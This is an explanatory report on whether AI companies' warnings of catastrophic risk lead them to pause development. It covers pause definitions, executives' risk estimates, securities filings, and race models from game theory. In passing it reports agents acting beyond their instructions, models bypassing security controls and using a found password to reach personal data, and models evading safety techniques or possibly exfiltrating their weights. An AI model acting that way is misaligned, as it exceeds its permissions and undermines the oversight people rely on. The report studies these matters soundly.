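# Do corporate warnings of extreme AI risk lead companies to pause development?

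## What counts as a pause

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that their own technology could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has promised to stop work on any system that threatens to escape control, and in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for slower development. Executives and journalists use "pause" for anything from a late product launch to a halt in research, so the term needs a definition before anyone can judge whether such statements change what the companies do.

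People in the field often express the danger as a *p(doom)*, an informal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put it at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). An executive who believes the risk is 10% and promises to stop only at near-absolute risk, a probability close to 100%, can keep building without breaking that promise.

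### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and few companies can afford to build one. The main Western developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; and Microsoft, which has long sold OpenAI's models and now also trains its own. Leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By that estimate, a US company that stopped alone for half a year could expect to fall behind its US competitors.

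Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and other data, using many thousands of chips. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks. The company's own staff then use and test it before any public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, estimate that this stage lasts weeks or months. They cite Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this delay as an example of a company keeping its work in-house.

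Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks set thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a set response from the company. They also cover how the company will protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, how it will limit people's use of the model, and when it will call off a release.

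### The scale of possible responses

A company that fears what its model could do has many options short of stopping. Ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, they are:

| Response | What the company gives up | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | Staff time, and some usefulness if the model refuses harmless requests | Training, internal use and sales |
| Delay a release | Weeks or months of revenue | Training and internal use |
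| Restrict a release | Most customers, or some of the model's abilities | Training, internal use and sales to chosen users |
| Shelve a model | All outside revenue from that model | Internal use, and work on its successor |
| Withdraw a product | Revenue it already earns, and the customers who relied on it | Other products and research |
| Pause training | Time against rivals | Sales of existing models, and often research |
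| Abandon a line of work | Any future market in it | Everything else |

Companies routinely use safeguards that need not delay a launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members commonly filter dangerous material out of training data, make a model unlearn what it has already picked up, run classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and monitor users. Shelving, by contrast, means that a company cancels or indefinitely postpones the release of a finished or nearly finished model, after it has paid for the training.

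The order is only approximate. Withdrawing a popular product could easily cost more than a short pause, and a company can take several steps at once, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026. It held back the general release of new models until it had better classifiers against misuse, limited its own staff's use of one model, and postponed the pretraining of another from November until at least January. It will also try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

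Press reports of that announcement conflated the steps. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, said the six-week delay applied to the public release. ABC News, carrying an Associated Press story, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, said it applied to pretraining. A pretraining delay puts Anthropic several rows further down the table than a release delay.

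A pause is a deliberate stop to training or developing a model or class of models, with or without a set end date. It can be narrow, as in August 2026, when OpenAI paused only "some" training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In September it stopped training its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Both were unilateral pauses, in which one company stops while its rivals continue. In a coordinated pause, several companies or countries stop together, ideally with some way of checking on each other.

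In a slowdown, unlike a pause, development continues at a deliberately lower pace. Reuters described the September calls as calls for a pause, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the pretraining delay but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent because Anthropic paused one training run and rejected a pause for the field. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, contains a third idea, a limit on how far AI should surpass people. Such a limit need not stop anything now, and the company thinks it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

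### Delaying a release and pausing development

Researchers use the term *internal deployment* for a company's use of its own models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites one definition, which covers systems available only to employees and perhaps a few outside experts. A company may never release such a model. Shelving a model therefore keeps it from being sold as a product, but the company may still use it internally.

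The most valuable use of that tool is building the next model. Amodei has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which cites both remarks, concludes that this advantage is too valuable for a company in a close race to give up. When AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal data and interview its staff. In autumn 2026 they estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they credited much of the gain to AI.

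Many AI researchers expect companies to hold back their best models for this reason. Of 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views*, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth thought they would release them. One said a company could keep the large model internal and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. An outsider who saw that a powerful model was never released could easily mistake a commercial decision for restraint.

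How much a delayed release achieves depends on the danger. Keeping a model from the public removes most of the risk that criminals will use it to break into computer systems, though it could still be stolen. But the danger of people losing control of a model starts before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes how a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, and points out that tests before release cannot catch what happens during training. OpenAI accepted part of this in a survey answer published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), saying that models at "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, need extra safeguards during development whether or not it ever releases them. It added that it had no such model at the time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)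 found little sign that anyone governed the internal use of highly advanced systems.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back from release can make matters worse, because a wide gap between public and internal models leaves society less able to understand what is coming and react to it.

Even a real pause in training may slow development very little. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause "substantial", given how close its rivals are. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimated that it would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model's figure slightly too low. The 14-day wait is shorter but would have more effect, because it keeps researchers from using the newest models, whereas during a pause in pretraining they can go on improving their methods with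 the help of existing ones. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's model estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in legislation, would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

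### Linking a statement to a pause

If a chief executive warns of catastrophe and the company later halts a training run, researchers can easily check that the warning came first. It is harder to show that the company would not have stopped anyway. Researchers can't observe what the same company would have done without the warning, so they have to rely on indirect evidence from a rival that gave no warning, the company's earlier schedule, or records of the decision.

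Warnings are only one possible explanation for OpenAI's halt in September 2026. It came about two weeks after Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with staff, but also hours after the company disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. Lotz attributes the halt to a model that got around security controls to reach the internet. Either incident could have led OpenAI to stop the training even if no one had issued a warning. Lawmakers were also pressing the industry to slow down, and OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of its Astra model had led the company to stop taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers. This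 doesn't prove that the shortage drove the decision, but anyone who credits the warnings has to rule it out.

Other rival explanations can be checked against different evidence. A company may shelve a model because it performs worse than a competitor's, but cite safety because that sounds better. Test scores, or a quiet release some months later, can reveal this. A company responding to a legal threat or bad press will tend to pause soon after the lawsuit or headline, and so will companies that never warned of extinction.

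Anthropic's delay in November is a clearer case in one respect, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But the company had gone public eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. ABC News does not say why they rose, and one day's trading is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. If investors do reward a delay, though, the delay is little evidence of whether the company would give up money for safety.

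Companies may have commercial motives for issuing warnings. Anthropic called in June 2026 for AI laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its stock market listing days before. The timing does not establish a motive, but it does mean that such a statement is weak evidence of sincere alarm until the company sacrifices something for it.

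Even if a pause passes all these checks, there are two ways to explain its connection to the company's warnings. Speaking publicly may help cause the pause, because a public promise gives employees, customers and regulators something to hold the company to, and breaking it hurts the company's recruiting and reputation. Amodei describes a similar pressure among rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Alternatively, the warnings may predict the pause without causing it, because leaders who think the danger is real both warn about it and halt when a model frightens them.

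Anyone trying to influence these companies needs to know whether they pause because of what they have said publicly or because of what their leaders currently believe. If public statements bind companies, promises are worth getting even from executives who only half mean them. If belief matters more, a promise will last only as long as the conviction behind it, or until a new chief executive arrives. A company that kept an old promise to stop after its leaders had become less worried would be evidence that statements bind. Belief would be the better explanation if a company that had never warned anyone stopped on seeing the same test results. Amodei's own wording leans towards belief. He says Anthropic thinks that safe AI is possible, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders cannot easily tell when Anthropic's belief has changed.

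### What each kind of evidence can show

The wording of the statements comes first because it determines what a company promised, under what conditions, and whether any later conduct could break the promise. Economic theory can explain why a firm that sincerely fears catastrophe might keep developing AI, but it is not evidence of what any particular firm did. Written safety policies are more specific than speeches, and they show both what a company has committed to do at a given threshold and how easily it can change that commitment.

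Cases of delayed, shelved and withdrawn models show that companies sometimes stop, and they show at which step on the scale and after what kind of event. The sample is skewed, because a company can drop a plan without telling anyone and has an incentive to publicise a sacrifice. Comparing companies before and after the calls of September 2026 comes closer to testing cause, but it covers only a handful of firms and less than three months of conduct. Studies that score companies on their promises cover more firms and commitments, but their results depend heavily on what the scorers choose to count. Staff accounts, financial records and court filings are the best evidence of motive, because they can show what people argued inside the company and how much money was at stake. However, former employees may have grievances, and companies write financial filings with investors and lawyers in mind.

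## What companies have said about extreme risk

In December 2025 the technology news site Windows Central published *Microsoft’s AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has warned*. The full headline attributes to Suleyman the view that the odds of existential doom are "nearly absolute", and adds that Microsoft "could walk away from AI if risks escalate". The article quotes no such odds from Suleyman. Its only near-certain figure, 99.999999%, comes from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville.

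In an interview with Mishal Husain of Bloomberg, Suleyman described superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans combined at every task. He said it was very uncertain how anyone would contain such a system or align it with human interests. "Until we can prove that it will remain safe," he said, Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". Until shortly before the interview, a contract with OpenAI had limited what Microsoft could build. A revised agreement left it free to pursue superintelligence, and in November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to work on it.

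Windows Central printed that promise without its opening clause, which makes a conditional promise read more like a flat refusal. Even with the clause, the promise is demanding. Taken literally, it requires Microsoft to stop if a system could escape control and nobody has proved otherwise, which might happen when the chance of disaster is only a few per cent. The headline suggests that Microsoft would stop only if disaster were almost certain. But Suleyman did not say what would count as proof or who would judge it.

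Suleyman also left some doubt about what Microsoft would stop. Husain asked whether he meant that Microsoft would not release a superintelligence tool until the company was confident it could control it. "Yeah, I think that's right," Suleyman answered, and he called containment and alignment "red lines". This promise covers release but not development, so it is much weaker than the one he had made a few minutes earlier.

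He saw no evidence of large-scale harm and no sign that AI systems were improving themselves or operating autonomously. He expected that within five years, or perhaps ten, systems would start to emerge that could set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously. He wanted companies to declare how close they were to building such systems.

Suleyman returned to the subject in an interview with Axios on 30 November 2026. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he said, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), and it was "very straightforward that we should stop entirely". International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) took this as advice to the whole industry. The wording was slightly looser than in 2025, when Microsoft needed proof of safety to continue. The reason to stop was now a failure to align the system, so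 a developer that did not know whether its system was aligned could arguably carry on, whereas the earlier wording would have required it to stop. These were spoken answers, so the change may be accidental, and Microsoft's written policies are a better guide to what would make it stop.

### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Statements about extreme risk differ in how much they commit the speaker to. A probability estimate commits the speaker to nothing.

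The best-known estimates from people at AI companies are these:

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Time span | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | 2023 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given | 2024 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 2025 |
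| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | 2026 |

Such figures don't all measure the same thing, though journalists often put them side by side as if they did. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But the 25% Amodei gave Axios in 2025 was for things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). A collapse of civilisation with many survivors would fit Amodei's description but not Nolan's.

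The time span of a risk estimate matters as much as the event, but Hubinger's is the only estimate in the table that has one. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year. Amodei's 25% could be a much higher or much lower annual risk than that, depending on whether he had a decade or a century in mind.

Hubinger was also the most specific about the cause of the risk. He posted his estimate in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had publicly resigned from Anthropic. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly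 on track" to solve the problem. He offered the figure as his personal view, so it is not a statement of Anthropic's position.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% but says that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, agrees that the figures are guesses but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That is a fair reading, but so much uncertainty is itself a reason for caution.

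No frontier developer or chief executive of one appears to have put the risk near 100%. The highest widely reported figure from a company head is Amodei's 25%. The near-certain figures come from Yampolskiy. Axios gives his estimate as 99.99%, and Windows Central gives it as 99.999999%.

Paul Christiano comes closest to an exception. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, and in 2026 he joined its board and safety committee. If developers build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die. This confident forecast assumes that nobody improves the methods. Christiano may expect the methods to improve or the companies to wait, so he may not think catastrophe is nearly certain. A promise to stop when catastrophe is nearly certain would therefore not require any company to stop today, based on its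 own leaders' published estimates.

### Promises and appeals

Conditional promises commit companies to more, and how much depends on the condition. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A company that put the risk of catastrophe at 25% could continue under this promise, since it would still think safety the more likely outcome. Suleyman's 2025 promise would require the same company to stop, because a 25% risk is far from proof of safety. Neither promise names an outside judge, so an outsider could accuse either company of bad faith but would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

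Many of the best-known warnings are requests for other people to act. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI. The statement is important because the heads of the leading laboratories publicly acknowledged that their technology might cause human extinction. However, it gave no probability or deadline and required no action from the signatories, so they could all continue building AI without violating its terms.

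The calls of 2026 were more specific. After Anthropic proposed slower development, the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies made similar calls, according to The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*. Such an appeal can be sincere and still leave the speaker free to continue development until everyone else agrees. It can also be a way to shift responsibility, since a chief executive who asks governments to act can blame them if they don't.

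Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to join in. According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), he cited liability and competition, and plaintiffs have since made the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals. Competitors who agree to produce less, or to produce more slowly, can look like a cartel. The suit adds a legal risk to public appeals that was small in 2023, when people signed a sentence about extinction, and it gives companies that would rather not slow down a respectable reason to refuse.

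### Warnings to investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that lists the main risks to its business. Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October 2026, and risks take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX bought Musk's xAI in February and filed to sell shares a few months later. Risks take up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing.

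Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged people "within our organization" shared the concern. It warned that autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without any human intervening. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. The models have also gotten better at evading some safety techniques, and the company said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It doubted that any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

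Some of this had already happened in a milder form. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Even so, the incidents came within a year of Suleyman's remark that he saw no indication of AI systems operating autonomously.

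SpaceX's warnings about AI were more conventional. In its *S-1/A*, an amended filing from June 2026, the company cautioned that the output of its chatbot, Grok, could be "flawed, insufficient, of poor quality", or illegal. It said that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried "heightened risks", including explicit images and misinformation. It also warned that governments might restrict or ban AI if people came to see it as very disruptive to society. The risk factor on harmful AI output does not mention extinction or a loss of human control, although Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity as high as 20%. Elsewhere, the company gives extinction as a reason to settle other planets, saying it does not want humans to meet "the same fate as dinosaurs" (Fortune, 2026).

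Such sections list worst cases for legal reasons. US securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and disclosure also helps protect them from later lawsuits, according to a Reuters story on SpaceX by Satter, Wang and Dastin. Shareholders will find it hard to argue that a company misled them about a danger it had disclosed. Lawyers therefore have much more reason to include a risk than to omit it, and a company can list a risk without expecting it to happen. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

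The length of a risk section is weak evidence for the same reason. By Mills's figures, Anthropic's has about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's had, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, wrote 50,400. Anthropic's list is unusual for its content. SpaceX faced the same law and chose much tamer language about AI, so the law alone does not explain why Anthropic wrote about threats to humanity. The difference could reflect what the two companies believe, or what Anthropic's staff had already said in public. After Hubinger's post, shareholders' lawyers would have had an obvious reason to challenge a filing that left out extinction.

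Even these warnings contain no promise to stop development. Anthropic presents the dangers as risks to its revenue, reputation and legal position, as the form requires. It also tells investors that its success depends on building the most capable models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

### The dispute over sincerity

Critics have two main explanations for why a company would advertise the dangers of its own product. One is marketing. A warning that a technology could end the world implies that it is very powerful, and a company that worries about it in public looks more responsible than its competitors. The State of AI, an industry site, argues that for five years talking about existential risk had unusually few drawbacks for Anthropic, because it helped to set the company apart from its rivals. Suleyman's interview partly fits this explanation.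 When Husain asked whether he was trying to set Microsoft apart, he talked about the company's reputation for care and pointed out that 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 use its software.

The other explanation is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. A company in the lead gains if everyone has to slow down, because its rivals cannot catch up. Large companies can also afford licences and audits that would bankrupt a small one. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified to the US Senate alongside Altman, who was asking for a licensing system. Marcus also wanted regulation, but he warned that badly designed rules could keep small companies out and achieve little else.

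Critics mainly point to the timing. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people read it as either a public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing", according to Axios. The company's June call for a slowdown came within days of its reported filing for the listing. But Anthropic's staff spoke about risk often in 2026, and the company spent June to November preparing to sell shares, so almost anything they said in those months came shortly before a share sale. Hubinger was also responding to Coxon's resignation, and Coxon chose its date. Hubinger admitted in the post that the company has no plan for controlling its future product, which would be an unusual way to attract investors.

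Anthropic's S-1, the filing it wrote to sell shares, fits poorly with the marketing explanation. If fear sold shares, the filing should be full of it. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He also thought it understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A defender of the marketing theory could reply that companies tailor the message, alarming recruits and lawmakers while reassuring fund managers. That is possible, but it would mean that investors were not the audience for the alarm, so the timing of the share sale would not explain much.

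The regulatory-capture explanation partly fits the events of September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and asked for a slowdown, while Zuckerberg objected. Suleyman's support fits less well, because he has said that Microsoft needs to become self-sufficient in AI by training its own frontier models, and a freeze would leave it dependent on others. But Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI and sells its models, so it profits from OpenAI's lead. Self-interest could also explain a call from someone who is behind. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, and in the same month he registered xAI, which could have used the time to catch up. If leaders want a pause to stay ahead and followers want one to catch up, self-interest can explain anyone's call for a pause, so the call itself is not evidence of a hidden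 motive.

Defenders of the companies note that many of the speakers held these views before they had AI products to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and Musk started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google to lead the field, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic partly over concerns about OpenAI's approach to safety, as Bloomberg notes. Hinton, who has no chatbot to promote, gives an estimate similar to theirs.

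This is good evidence that the fear was not invented for a sales campaign, but weaker evidence about the present. Altman had little to lose by warning about AI in 2015, and he now runs a company that would lose a great deal by acting on the warning. Someone can also hold a belief sincerely and still mention it more often when it is useful. Even proof of sincerity would not show that a company will pause, because the history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that sincere fear can lead people to start another laboratory.

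A costly signal would be better evidence of sincerity. This is an act or statement that is believable because someone insincere would not accept its consequences. Warnings carry more risk for companies than they did in 2023. They now attract antitrust suits, and politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, can use them to argue for shutting the work down. These consequences are uncertain, though, and a company might accept them in exchange for publicity or friendlier rules. Lost sales or a lost lead over competitors would be stronger evidence.

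The two explanations also predict different behaviour. A company using fear as marketing should warn most loudly before funding rounds and product launches, and go quiet when the warnings start to drive customers away. If its leaders believe the warnings, their risk estimates should change with research results. A company seeking regulatory capture should favour rules that burden small competitors most, and lose interest in a slowdown once a rival overtakes it. A sincere company should accept the limits that hurt it most, such as a cap on the largest training runs, and keep asking for them after falling behind.

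Private records would be even better evidence. If executives describe the same dangers in internal emails and board papers, where they have no outside audience to impress, the marketing theory becomes much less plausible. The critics are right if executives discuss extinction there mainly as a message to test on customers and legislators.

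## Why a firm that fears catastrophe might keep building

A chief executive can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still have a reason to keep building it. If other companies will build the same systems anyway, a company that stops may change only who builds them first. Whether that reasoning holds depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on what rivals would do.

### A race in which every team fears disaster

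*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a catastrophe, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

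A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A firm could have a high e without hating its rivals, for example if it would go bankrupt by losing the race.

The model's Nash equilibrium is the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it was going to win anyway, it has made disaster more likely by ε, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams benefit from cutting safety until the expected gain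 and loss are equal, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

The other two cases give each team knowledge of its own capability, or of everyone's. With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
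| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case in the table, and adding teams does too, with one exception. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak will skip precautions to gain speed, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will do the same to stay ahead. Adding teams makes the race safer only if teams know just their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ). In that case, only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

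Every team in this model would hate a disaster, yet two of them still run a 50% risk of one. So a company's recklessness is poor evidence that its leaders don't believe their own warnings. But the authors mention that the model leaves out uncertainty about capabilities and outcomes, enmity that differs between pairs of teams, and any process that unfolds over time. It also leaves out revenue along the way, government, and any way for a team to stop and see whether the others stop too.

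### What happens when firms can react

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Although the firms care only about profit, they are certain to race only when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing (in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up) can both be stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high, of the two, only pacing is stable.

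For two firms that are level with each other and with safety research, pacing together pays better than racing together once the effective rate of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If racing added 15 percentage points to annual profit growth, the rate of disaster would have to exceed about 15% a year for pacing to pay better.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan's players decide whether to deploy a system that would give the first mover a decisive advantage. If a rival's system goes wrong, the player that waited dies as well, so the loss from a catastrophe counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out. A larger catastrophe therefore deters no one and instead widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect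 to lose by it.

The two results differ largely because the papers make different assumptions about the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can slow down in response, while Tan's player assumes the rival is already accelerating. Tan points out that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins, allows stable restraint, provided the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first.

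The same difference explains a disagreement about secrecy. In the 2013 model, knowing about rivals is dangerous because a team learns how close the race is but cannot respond to what the others do next. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a time, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a large lead before its rival notices. For companies that already know they are in a close race, the effect Fudenberg and Koh describe probably matters more.

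### When one firm's pause lowers the risk

The following illustration is original rather than taken from these papers, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that catastrophe has probability *a* if a firm continues, *b* if it pauses while its rival continues, and *c* if both pause. The firm considers itself the more careful of the two, so *b* is higher than *a*, and a joint pause is safest of all. Let *q* be the chance that the rival follows the firm's example. Pausing then leaves a risk of *qc* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which is lower than *a* whenever

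*q* > (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*)

The fraction is the extra danger from stopping while the rival keeps building, divided by the danger that disappears if the rival stops too.

A firm might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it continues, 25% if it pauses but its rival does not, and 2% if both pause. On safety grounds alone, it should pause if it thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that the rival will follow. If it instead put those three risks at 98%, 99% and 2%, it should pause if it thinks that chance is more than about 1%.

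The most common defence of continuing is that a worse rival would build the technology, but the formula limits how far this defence can go. The risk from a rival cannot exceed 100%, so *b* cannot exceed 1 and the threshold cannot exceed (1 − *a*)/(1 − *c*). With *c* at 2%, that ceiling is 82% for a firm that puts its own risk at 20%, 51% for one at 50%, and only 2% for one at 98%. At moderate estimates, then, a firm that greatly distrusts its rival can reasonably continue unless it is fairly confident that the rival would pause too. When a firm puts its own risk near 100%, the defence has almost no force, because the rival could hardly be worse. The estimates that company heads have published are low enough that the defence can still work.

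This result depends on a joint pause being much safer than carrying on. A pessimist may think that nobody will ever learn to control such systems and that a pause would only delay catastrophe. If *c* is 97% instead of 2%, the firm at 98% needs a 50% chance of being followed before a pause helps.

The number of rivals also matters. A US company has several at home and more in China, and *q* is the chance that all the relevant ones stop. If each of three rivals independently has a 50% chance of following, the chance that all three do is 12.5%. That is too low to justify a pause for the firm at 20%, but easily high enough for the firm at 98%.

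The weakest part of the defence is the assumption that *b* is higher than *a*. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at most one of them is right. If the firm is no more careful than its rival, the threshold falls to zero and any chance of being followed justifies a pause. In the first example, a firm that overrates its own caution by five percentage points has no case for continuing. Founders of AI companies have repeatedly acted on the belief that they would be safer than their rivals, as OpenAI's founders did with Google.

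The company's own behavior can also change *q*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that hires and builds as fast as it can, while saying nobody would follow its pause, therefore makes rivals less likely to follow one.

### Profit, benefits and doubt

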